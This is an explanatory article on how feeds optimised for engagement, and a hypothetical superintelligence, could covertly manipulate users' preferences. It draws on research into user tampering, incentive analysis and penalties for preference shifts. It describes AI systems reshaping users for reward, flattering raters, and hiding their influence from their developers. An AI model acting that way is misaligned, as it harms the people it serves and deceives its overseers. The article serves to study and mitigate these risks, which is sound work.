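# How a superintelligent AI could manipulate people through personalised addictive content, and why that would be hard to detect

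## The scenario and the terms it needs

Personalised AI manipulation is a threat scenario in AI safety research in which a highly capable AI learns what holds one person's attention, supplies it, and uses that hold to change what the person believes, wants and does. The most serious form involves a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including social ones (the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in much the same way). No such AI exists, but weaker systems already choose or generate content for individual people, so researchers can measure some of the scenario and have to extrapolate the rest.

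An invented case illustrates the worry. Maria is a school secretary who spends an hour after dinner watching short videos that an AI makes for her alone. In January they are mostly about gardens and old houses. By spring more of them are about real burglaries, several in streets she knows. She stops going to choir on Thursdays because she no longer likes the walk home. She sees less of two friends from the choir and more of an online neighbourhood group that one of the videos mentioned. In November she votes for a council candidate she would not have chosen a year earlier, and she can explain why, with correct figures. Nobody has lied to her, and the feed has only determined which true things she saw, how often, and in what mood.

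The AI is responsible for Maria's year only if five conditions hold. The system, or whoever runs it, must have a motive to influence her. The system must know enough about her, and its content must hold her attention. That content must then change what she believes or does, and the change must be useful to someone or something. If any condition is missing, the problem is smaller. For example, a feed that holds Maria's attention for hours without changing her opinions only takes up her evening. If it shifts her opinions in no particular direction, it may still harm her, but it gives nobody power over her.

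### Feeds, engagement and reward

Most feeds today come from a recommender system, software that chooses which existing items each user sees. Maria's is a generated feed, in which an AI model makes the items. Both kinds are usually optimised for engagement, meaning measured attention to content, such as watch time, clicks, replies and return visits.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The system's horizon is how far ahead it counts reward, and with a long horizon it can learn to give up some reward tonight for more next month. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender cannot addict anyone in a single step, but a capable enough system optimising over many steps could try to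 shift a user gradually.

Engagement is a stand-in for what people want, and sometimes a poor one. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers used click data to learn which headlines appealed to the BBC's online readers, then scored 33 British and American outlets by the same measure. The Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun all scored above the BBC, even though the measure was based on the BBC's own readers. Burr and colleagues suspect that systems of this kind learn what people cannot resist rather than what they really want. Another possibility is that the readers do like tabloid headlines a bit, but like other things more. A system that has only click data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

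### Kinds of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including honest argument. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning rather than by giving reasons. Many authors define persuasion more narrowly. Burr and colleagues exclude deception and coercion, and Carroll and colleagues limit it to influence that the person knows about and accepts.

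A small piece of decision theory helps to keep the other terms apart. In the model that Burr and colleagues use, a person in situation $s_i$ picks the action $a^*$ with the highest expected utility:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{j} P(s_j \mid a, s_i)\, U(a, s_j)$$

$A$ is the set of actions open to the person, $P$ is what she believes each action will lead to, and $U$ is how much she values each result. Coercion works on $A$, by blocking actions or attaching conditions to them. A promotional video that the user cannot skip is a mild example. Deception, such as clickbait, leaves the choices open but gives the person false beliefs about them, so she reasons soundly from a wrong premise. In what Burr and colleagues call trading, which is more innocent, the system offers something the person values and gets a click in return.

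Nudging works because people use shortcuts to make decisions instead of calculating which option is best, and the way a choice is presented can exploit those shortcuts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term, define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. The standard example is a pre-ticked box on an organ donor form.

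The description so far assumes that the person doesn't change. Burr and colleagues use the term "second-order effects" for changes in $P$ or $U$ themselves after long exposure, which alter what the person believes about the world or wants from it. A preference shift is a change in $U$ that the system causes. Maria's year consists almost entirely of second-order effects. This is part of why it is hard to object to any single evening, since each night the feed gave her something she was by then inclined to watch.

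Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation need not involve a false belief. If I want to keep you off a plane, I can tell you about real recent crashes. Coercion is not manipulation, since a person under threat still reasons well about the one acceptable option left. Whether nudges count is disputed. The donor form may do good, but it still works through inertia.

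### Does manipulation require intent?

Maria's feed looks manipulative. Yet possibly nobody meant it to do what it did, and philosophers disagree on whether manipulation without intent is manipulation at all. Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions along four axes:

- Incentives: does changing the person raise the reward that the system receives in training?
- Intent: does the system act as though it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective?
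- Covertness: how far is the person unaware of the way the system is trying to change her?
- Harm: would she, on balance, have been better off without it?

None of the four is easy to apply. An incentive can exist even if the system lacks the data or capacity to learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, but they find no general answer to what the person must be unaware of. Maria knows that an AI makes her videos, but not that her pauses in February led to the burglaries. Harm depends on values, so people who disagree about the council candidate will also disagree about whether Maria was harmed.

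Intent is the hardest part of defining manipulation. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator pursue some aim and be reckless about the means. Requiring intent excludes accidents. A system that tries things at random during training may use a harmful, covert tactic once and never repeat it, and "manipulation" seems too strong a word for that. But intent is hard to test for in practice. Formal tests check, roughly, whether the system had alternatives and took the action that its own model of the world rated at least as good as any other. Applying them requires reading that model, which in language models is implicit and hard to access. Legal definitions differ too. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United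 States but need not be in the United Kingdom.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an essay for general readers, tells the story of an engineer who builds an algorithm for Instagram to find videos and advertisements that interest each user. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, next to advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic and others are appalled, but both groups keep watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen. The appalled viewers in particular seem to have been manipulated, yet if manipulation requires a manipulator with intentions, no manipulation took place.

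Dropping intent from the definition makes it too broad, as another example in the essay shows. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants by bypassing his reasoning, but nobody would call that manipulation.

The essay's solution is to count a behaviour as manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if that tendency is part of why the behaviour occurs. The stranger's face looks the way it does for reasons unrelated to its effect on Daniel, so it doesn't meet the second condition. The algorithm shows insurrection videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would have chosen to on reflection.

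This seems the most workable account for systems that learn from human responses, because training keeps behaviours because of their effects. It also separates manipulation from influence that nobody planned. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion that likewise does not require intent, describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 was checking the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient. Google had not wanted this. LaMDA changed his beliefs, but under the Cardiff University test that would be manipulation only if it bypassed his reasoning and training had favoured such replies partly for that effect. The test is hard to apply, however. In Maria's case, someone would have to show that the burglary videos stayed in her feed because they bypassed her judgement and not because she found them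 useful, and both produce the same watch time.

### Three versions of the scenario

Discussions of this subject often slide between three different systems, and a claim that holds for one can be false of another.

The plainest version is a system trained only for engagement. Nobody behind it cares how Maria votes. Her views change because the change makes her watch more or makes her easier to predict. The dispute over intent matters most in this version. Carroll and colleagues give some evidence from real platforms. They observe that the spread of angry posts and clickbait fits the hypothesis that recommenders learned to exploit them, and that companies had to demote such content deliberately, though they add that supply, demand and the shape of social networks are probably part of the cause. When *Artificial Influence* appeared, it was still unclear whether recommenders make their users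 more predictable in practice. The system would show Maria whatever held her attention most easily, which might be far-right videos or competitive baking, so this version doesn't predict which way her views would move.

In a second version, which does not require a superintelligence, people use the system to influence others. A company, a political party or a government chooses how to influence people and for what purpose, so their intent is clear. *Artificial Influence* describes a chatbot that plays a user's romantic partner. When he messages it after a televised debate, it asks what he thought, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate, in terms tailored to him. Questions about who has the money, data and legal permission to run such a system apply to this version.

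The boundary between these two is less clear than it seems. A company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts its recommender, keeping the changes that raise profits, may select for long-term manipulation without anyone there deciding to. Carroll and colleagues raise this possibility even for systems that optimise only short-term measures.

In the remaining version, the system has its own aims and influences people to achieve them. Suppose it needs Maria's employer to adopt a piece of software, or needs voters to oppose a law that would restrict it. The system could stop holding Maria's attention once it had changed her mind. This is the only version in which it makes sense to say that the system hides its influence from its own developers because exposure would defeat its plans. Bostrom, Daniel Kokotajlo and Beth Barnes have each written about how influence over people could end in humans losing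 control of AI. Nobody has measured a superintelligence doing this. Experiments on present systems give evidence about individual steps, such as whether tailored messages work better, but not about whether a far more capable system would combine those steps or have aims that would lead it to.

### Where the idea came from

Two texts from 2018 contain most of the scenario, and neither relies on a superintelligence. Burr and colleagues described the mechanism, in which a program's reward depends on what a person does, and the person is also learning. They described two loops that could reinforce themselves. In the first, a reader's politics shape what she clicks, the recommender offers more of the same, her views adapt to what she sees, and she clicks on something a little more extreme. In the second, a user finds something he likes and comes back, and the system learns more about how to please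 him with each visit, which might end in addiction. They noted that the reviews available to them did not support classing heavy social media use as a behavioural addiction. They also cited a study by a team working with Facebook, which found that the news feed algorithm only slightly reduced the opposing views people saw, and that people's own choice of friends limited those views more.

In March 2018, the week the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data was in the news, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wrote on Twitter that privacy was the lesser problem. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reported that he worried more about Facebook's use of information "as a psychological control vector". He also held that essentially none of this applied to Google. Fil Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studies fake news, told Nautilus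 that search engines exploit some of the same biases as Facebook.

A week later Chollet published an essay, *What Worries Me About AI*. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* quotes passages in which an algorithm identifies content that has shifted the views of people with a similar psychological profile, then shows it to others like them. In time, he wrote, it might generate the most effective content "from scratch, specifically for you". Chollet thought the technology of 2018 might already be enough for mass political control. Months earlier, he had published another essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is implausible, so one can take this danger seriously while doubting that superintelligence is coming.

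Mind Matters was not persuaded. It argued that supermarkets also engineer every detail, from the lighting to the direction shoppers walk, and nobody panics, because people know from experience that they can shop elsewhere. This is a fair reply to the idea that a feed controls people outright, and in one respect Maria is freer than a shopper, since she has to eat but does not have to watch videos. But a supermarket has one floor plan for everybody and does not rearrange it overnight for a shopper who nearly left without buying anything. The reply also depends on Maria noticing what the feed was doing and being able to stop if she wanted to.

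## Why a system rewarded by human responses learns to change the humans

Maria's feed could learn to change her opinions without anyone deciding that it should. Three conditions would be enough: the feed's reward depends on how she responds, the items it shows can change how she responds, and it optimises over a long enough period for that change to increase its reward. The mathematics is fairly simple and hard to dispute, but how well it describes real feeds is much less clear, because nearly all the experiments use simulated people.

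### The user as part of the problem

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the user's mind inside this description. (Micah Carroll also led the 2023 paper on defining manipulation.) For a feed, the model works like this. At step $t$ the system holds a record $s_t$ of what it has shown and how the user responded. The user has a state of mind $\theta_t$, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates an item, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Showing an item is an action $a_t$. What happens next follows the probabilities

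$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the item affects both the record and the state of mind in which she meets the following item. Her engagement is the reward $R$, and it depends on her state of mind at that moment. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing items, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total over the horizon $H$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\theta_0, a_0) + R(\theta_1, a_1) + \dots + R(\theta_{H-1}, a_{H-1})\big]$$

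A policy can raise this total by choosing items that suit the user as she is, or by changing her state of mind so that the available items earn more reward. Reward gained either way counts the same toward the total.

Some invented numbers show when changing the user wins. Suppose a calm item always earns 0.6 units of engagement from a certain user. An outrage item earns only 0.4, but after ten of them she has acquired the taste, and each one earns 0.9 from then on. A system that looks one item ahead compares 0.6 with 0.4 and always shows calm items. Over a horizon of $H$ items, where $H$ is at least ten, calm items earn $0.6H$ and outrage items earn

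$$10 \times 0.4 + 0.9\,(H - 10) = 0.9H - 5$$

Showing outrage yields 2 units less reward over the first ten items, then 0.3 more on each item after that. Its total is higher once the horizon reaches 17 items (10.3 against 10.2), and over 100 items it is 85 against 60. Real tastes presumably take longer than ten videos to form, which would make the break-even horizon longer but wouldn't remove it.

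Many systems discount delayed rewards instead of using a fixed cut-off. They multiply the reward by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so a reward ten items away counts for $\gamma^{10}$ of its value. With the same numbers, outrage has the higher discounted reward if $0.4 + 0.5\gamma^{10} > 0.6$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above roughly 0.91.

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simple class of cases, in which a user has two possible states of mind and the system can move her from one to the other but not back. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then every optimal policy changes her, provided the horizon is long enough. The example meets this condition because 0.9 exceeds 0.6. The reward lost over the first ten items affects only how long the horizon must be.

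Some preferences may bring a system more reward than others, for reasons that aren't specific to outrage. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that a platform may have more content for some preferences, or that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. Predictability could matter too, since a system can serve people better if it can predict what they will click on.

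### Control incentives

A system can change people as a side effect, without the change contributing anything to its reward. To separate this from influence that the reward favours, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the task as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. The recommendation affects the user's opinions, her opinions affect her clicks, and her clicks are the reward. They define an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable $X$ as a situation in which, whichever optimal policy the system follows,

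$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X(d)} - U \,\big|\, o\big] \neq 0$$

Here $o$ is what the system observes before it decides, and $U$ is its total reward. $U_{X(d)}$ is the reward it would get if $X$ responded to some decision $d$ while everything else responded to the decision the system actually makes. The question is whether choosing an action purely for its effect on $X$ would affect the system's total reward.

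They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but her original opinions do not, because the system cannot change what she thought before it started. An opinion that shifts without affecting clicks is not on such a path either. This formal condition resembles the Cardiff University requirement that a tendency to influence people be part of why the behaviour occurs. But the diagram only shows that an incentive is possible. Whether it exists in a given feed depends on the numbers, as in the outrage example.

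*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies the same method to recommenders that learn by reinforcement. It begins with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A realistic diagram therefore needs a variable for interests that the system does not record. With that variable included, the diagram has a path from the recommendation, through the user's later interests, to later clicks.

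Kasirzadeh and Evans call influence along this path "user tampering" and distinguish a system that could learn it from one that has. A policy exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Nobody can observe that world for a real platform, but it is easy to build in a simulation.

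They also argue that the problem differs from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that computes its reward. A recommender that changes Maria is changing its environment and leaves that function alone. Several proposed fixes for reward tampering assume that the hidden variable has no effect on what the system observes next. That assumption fails for a recommender, which could not learn to recommend anything without information about whether its recommendations succeeded.

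### What simulated feeds learn

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a system on simulated users. In each run it made 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five kinds of user ranged from strong left to strong right. A strong left user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. An article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This rule deliberately simplified the findings of studies in which heavy exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

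With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the run finding out their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. This made them more partisan, so they clicked more often when the system returned to left-wing articles. It tampered with every kind of user except centrists.

The researchers built this effect into their simulated users, so the result is not evidence that real people work this way. But it shows that a standard algorithm can discover a strategy that looks wrong in the short run and depends on a fact about the users that it was never given. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a basic form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action, because it provably converges on the best policy. Large platforms would need less predictable methods based on neural networks, which might learn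 a policy that is less effective at tampering.

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation used a different account of how tastes change, adapted from economics. Simulated users gradually adopted preferences that suited what they expected the feed to offer, while giving some weight to what they already liked. The simulation represented preferences as directions on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees, but they chose less randomly in two other regions, which made them easier to serve there. A system trained with a long horizon drove users strongly away from their starting preferences and gathered them in one region. A myopic system, which maximises only the next reward, had the same kind of effect, but it was much weaker.

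They too had chosen conditions in which changing people would increase the system's reward, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this kind of undesirable influence occurs in practice. Companies have, however, used long-horizon training. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that brought significant performance gains. Those gains show that counting later rewards helps a platform, but not whether the improvement came from understanding users better or from changing them.

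### Shortening the horizon

If a system learns to provoke outrage only when its horizon is at least 17 items, an obvious remedy is to train it with a horizon of 16. This removes some kinds of influence altogether, because training can't teach a system a plan that takes longer than its horizon. But it also makes the system less capable. For instance, a tutor with a horizon of one exercise would have no incentive to teach anything difficult.

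A short horizon also causes problems. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes the user trust the recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while a system that looks further ahead does not. They report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to reward the system for giving Maria a new taste.

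A short horizon also doesn't protect a user whose taste has already begun to form. In the outrage example, someone who has already seen five of the ten items, perhaps during a week of bad news, needs only five more, and the break-even horizon falls from 17 items to nine. Once the taste has formed, even the most short-sighted system shows outrage every time, because outrage earns 0.9 and the alternative earns 0.6.

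Making sure a system is short-sighted is also surprisingly hard. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their results by changing their own data. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can get better at predicting, or it can make its users easier to predict by changing what they want or driving away those it predicts badly. The paper calls an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a capable enough learner would pick it up under the given training method, and pursued if the system acts on it. Training with a short horizon is meant to keep an incentive hidden, but does not remove it.

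Their test for this is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. They set the discount factor to zero, so the agent counted only the current round and should never have cooperated. With ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop the agents often cooperated, especially in large populations, although the reward was the same.

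The selection step favoured agents that happened to have made good investments earlier. A company that keeps whichever feed changes raise profits is running the same kind of outer loop. Even without an outer loop, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs of plain Q-learning with the same zero discount factor. Its habits made cooperation coincide with the benefits of earlier cooperation.

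Krueger and colleagues found a comparable effect in a toy news recommender. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, users' interests drifted further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only among learners that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly. Below that level, the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training. This is weak evidence, from a very small model, that more capable systems act on incentives that weaker ones do not. The main reason to expect this of a superintelligence is mathematical. If changing people raises the reward, a better optimiser is more likely to discover that.

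They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't collect the later rewards of its own earlier actions. This brought the agents in the game close to their original behaviour in most settings, but it did not work well in the news recommender.

### Changing what the system is paid for

A designer can change the reward instead of shortening the horizon. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. In the outrage example, a model of the user's original taste would value every outrage item at 0.4, however many she had seen. Over 100 items, outrage would score 40 and calm items 60, so calm items would score higher at any horizon. For this to work, the model must predict what the original user would do, unaffected by the posts she has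 seen since. One way to get such predictions is to train the model on how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it alone.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model goes out of date when a user's interests change without the system's influence. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, for example, the system will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model from her recent behaviour would solve this, but that behaviour also reflects the feed's influence on her.

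A system may also be unsafe even if its diagram has no path through the user's opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines a content recommender that an earlier analysis of this kind had found safe. On one plausible reading, the system would still adapt its recommendations if people started responding to them differently. It would then be influencing users in a goal-directed way, which the simpler diagram would not show.

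Path-specific objectives, proposed by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt in 2022, work on the same causal path. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe the method in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. In their account, the designer identifies the path by which recommendations change preferences and prevents the algorithm from using anything on that path as a means to its end. Preferences may still change, but the system has no incentive to change them. Krueger and colleagues think this is often preferable to giving the system an incentive to keep people the same, since good arguments and new evidence ought to change minds. The drawback is that a system with no incentive to influence people can still harm them, because it also has no incentive to avoid effects such as making Maria afraid of burglars.

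Penalising the system for changing users' preferences deals with that problem directly. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues first trained a model to predict how users' preferences would develop. They trained it only on lists of the items shown and the choices users made, which a real platform also has. It predicted preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules of the simulation.

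They then defined two "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they were willing to trust. One was no change from the starting preferences. The other was whatever change a feed of randomly chosen items would cause, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system was rewarded for the user's actual engagement, plus the engagement that the same items would have earned if she had her starting preferences and if she had her random-feed preferences, all weighted equally. The following scores are for training on the simulated users themselves.

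| System | Engagement at the time | Same items, starting preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement with items that users would not originally have wanted. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by almost 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

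The results were less reassuring when the model's estimates replaced the true preferences. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But for the unpenalised long-horizon system, the estimated score under random-feed preferences was 2.05, while the true score was −1.09. An engineer who checked only that system before release would have seen a moderately good score.

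A random feed is also an awkward baseline. Without her feed, Maria would go to choir, where other people would influence her, rather than spend an hour watching random videos. Ashton and Franklin find the idea of penalising unwanted shifts promising but its execution lacking.

### Whose preferences count?

The numbers that describe outrage could also describe someone who finds her first ten string quartets dull, then acquires the taste and enjoys them more than anything she used to listen to. A system with a horizon of 16 would never introduce her to quartets, and neither would a system that valued them by her original taste. Most people would be glad to acquire a taste for quartets and sorry to acquire one for outrage, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

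Carroll and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a user named Bob, whom an AI can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob initially values the first exposure at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is already positive, so a system that maximises engagement converts him. Before the change, Bob would want the system never to expose him to the theories, but once he believes them, he would want it always to, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, and the same numbers could also describe influence that seems welcome. A designer therefore has to decide whether the system should serve Bob's earlier or later preferences.

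Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and each has a serious flaw.

| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's evaluation at each moment | It pays to create tastes that are easy to satisfy |
| Her evaluation of everything at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her evaluation at the start | It can lock her into old preferences, or even drive her away from them |
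| The evaluation she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that, and unwanted influence can remain |
| Her evaluation at each moment, with no influence on her allowed | Often the system can do nothing |
| The next response only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
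| Efficient policies that leave none of her possible selves worse off than having no system | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |

Chatbots have a version of the same problem. Developers commonly train them on people's comparisons of finished replies, which resembles the evaluation at the end. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can reward a model for winning the rater over by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. (Flattery was the reason OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.)

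A system that serves someone's starting preferences could drive him away from them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy, so his assistant encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves the preferences he started with.

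The last standard in the table is the most cautious. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total of a policy as the user would evaluate it in state of mind $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for a policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \geq EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

This standard permits a lesson that every version of the student would be grateful for, but forbids converting Bob. Its verdicts depend on what the rewards measure. If they measure engagement, such as watch time, they cannot fall below zero, so any feed scores at least as well as no feed, whatever the user thinks of it. The standard therefore needs evaluations in which people can say they would rather not have seen something.

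Another possibility is to ask people which changes they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes ordinary preferences from meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. It also covers preferences about how they change, since someone might be happy to have her mind changed by learning but object to reaching the same view through subliminal techniques. Ashton and Franklin argue that no remedy can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without information about these preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A system that only protected his existing tastes would not help him.

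They suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. Maria might accept more videos about old houses and decline those about burglaries. But a system that can predict how each video would change her has most of what it needs to manipulate her, so the proposal is safe only if the system has no reason to use those predictions for anything except asking for her consent.

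Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also try to change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change her ordinary preferences with her approval. In Carroll and colleagues' model, meta-preferences are part of $\theta$, like everything else that affects a person's evaluations. They seem to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, while a chronic illness can change both. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. By November Maria might well say, if asked, that a sensible person should keep up with the burglaries.

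## Fitting content to one person

Even if changing Maria would serve a feed's objective, the feed has to learn from her which videos would do it. It repeats the same loop with every video: it records what she does, infers something about her, chooses or makes the next item, measures her response, and updates its model of her.

### The loop, step by step

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit signals, such as ratings and stated preferences, from implicit ones, such as the moment someone leaves a chat. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to feeds. Maria never rates anything, so her feed relies on how long she watches, where she pauses, what she replays and how late it is. Kirk and colleagues expect intrusive profiling to be more likely when a system learns traits implicitly.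 They also don't assume that the person would endorse the result on reflection.

From these signals the system infers traits, which last, and states, such as being tired or lonely tonight. Suppose one viewer in ten is anxious about crime. Anxious viewers pause on 60 per cent of burglary videos, and everyone else pauses on 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a single pause raises the probability that Maria is anxious from 10 to 25 per cent:

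$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25$$

A second pause raises it to 50 per cent and a third to 75, provided each pause is independent evidence, which it may not be. If Maria paused all three times because she recognised the street, the pauses reveal where she lives and very little about how anxious she is. The same problem arises with Kasirzadeh and Evans's two students, who had the same click record for different reasons. Real systems mostly store a long list of numbers that helps to predict what a person will do, rather than a trait labelled "anxious", and it may not be obvious to anyone which numbers, if any, correspond to fear.

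Next the system needs an item. A recommender looks for one in its stock, while a generative model can use what it knows about the person as it writes. Language models produce text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation as a change in what the probability of the next word depends on:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) \quad \text{becomes} \quad p(w_t \mid w_{<t},\, U_i)$$

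Here $w_{<t}$ is the text so far and $U_i$ is the user. Kirk and colleagues compare the result to a bespoke suit rather than one bought off the shelf. A developer can supply $U_i$ by describing the user in the model's instructions, letting the model search her records, or retraining it on her feedback. The first method has become much easier. Kirk and colleagues note that by 2024 Google DeepMind had built a model that could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for an entire user profile.

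The system then compares what Maria does with what it predicted. If it predicted that she would watch a video to the end and she left after three seconds, it lowers its estimate for similar videos. The videos are also changing Maria, although this correction assumes that she stays the same. By November, the feed has an accurate model of her, but it has also helped to shape the person she has become.

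### Small experiments on each user

If the feed only ever repeated what had worked, Maria would still be watching gardens. Researchers call this exploiting. Exploring means showing an item whose effect is uncertain, partly to find out what happens. Learning systems usually need some of each, and one textbook rule combines them by giving every kind of video a score and showing the kind with the highest:

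$$\text{score}_k = \hat{\mu}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_k}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the share of videos of kind $k$ that she has watched to the end, $n_k$ is how many videos of that kind the system has shown her, and $t$ is how many videos she has seen in total. The second term is large for kinds that the system has hardly tried.

Say Maria has finished 60 of 100 garden videos and 2 of 4 burglary videos. She finishes a larger share of the garden videos, but burglary scores 2.02 against 0.90 for gardens, so the system shows her another burglary video. After 40 burglary videos, it has enough data to choose between the two topics. If she has finished 28 of them, burglary scores 1.20 against 0.91 for gardens, and the system keeps showing them. If she has finished only 4, burglary scores 0.60 and the system goes back to gardens.

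This amounts to an experiment with one subject, run without asking for her consent and without anyone having to write down a hypothesis. The system itself decides how to vary what Maria sees and records how her behaviour differs. Because it didn't wait for her to look for burglaries, it learns something about cause and effect that a record of her free choices would not show.

Each experiment is small, but they add up quickly. In an hour each evening, Maria watches 180 videos of 20 seconds each. If the feed uses one in twenty as an experiment, it runs nine on her each evening and more than 3,000 a year.

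That is enough to find large differences but not small ones. Suppose Maria finishes 70 per cent of one kind of video and 40 per cent of another. By ordinary statistical standards, the system needs about 40 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is under half an hour of viewing. If the true figures are 65 and 60 per cent, it needs nearly 1,500 of each, or about sixteen evenings of watching nothing else. So the system can't learn fine detail about Maria from her viewing alone. It has to use data from people who have behaved like her, which makes its model of her partly a guess based on a group.

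Beliefs are harder to measure than attention. A feed records within seconds whether a video held a viewer's attention, but data on how she votes would not arrive until an election, and might never arrive unless she mentions it. A system that learns by trial and error therefore gets good at holding people's attention long before it gets good at persuading them. A superintelligence might rely less on trials, since it could reason from everything people have written about how minds change. We can't find out how well that would work by experimenting on present systems.

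### From ranking to generating

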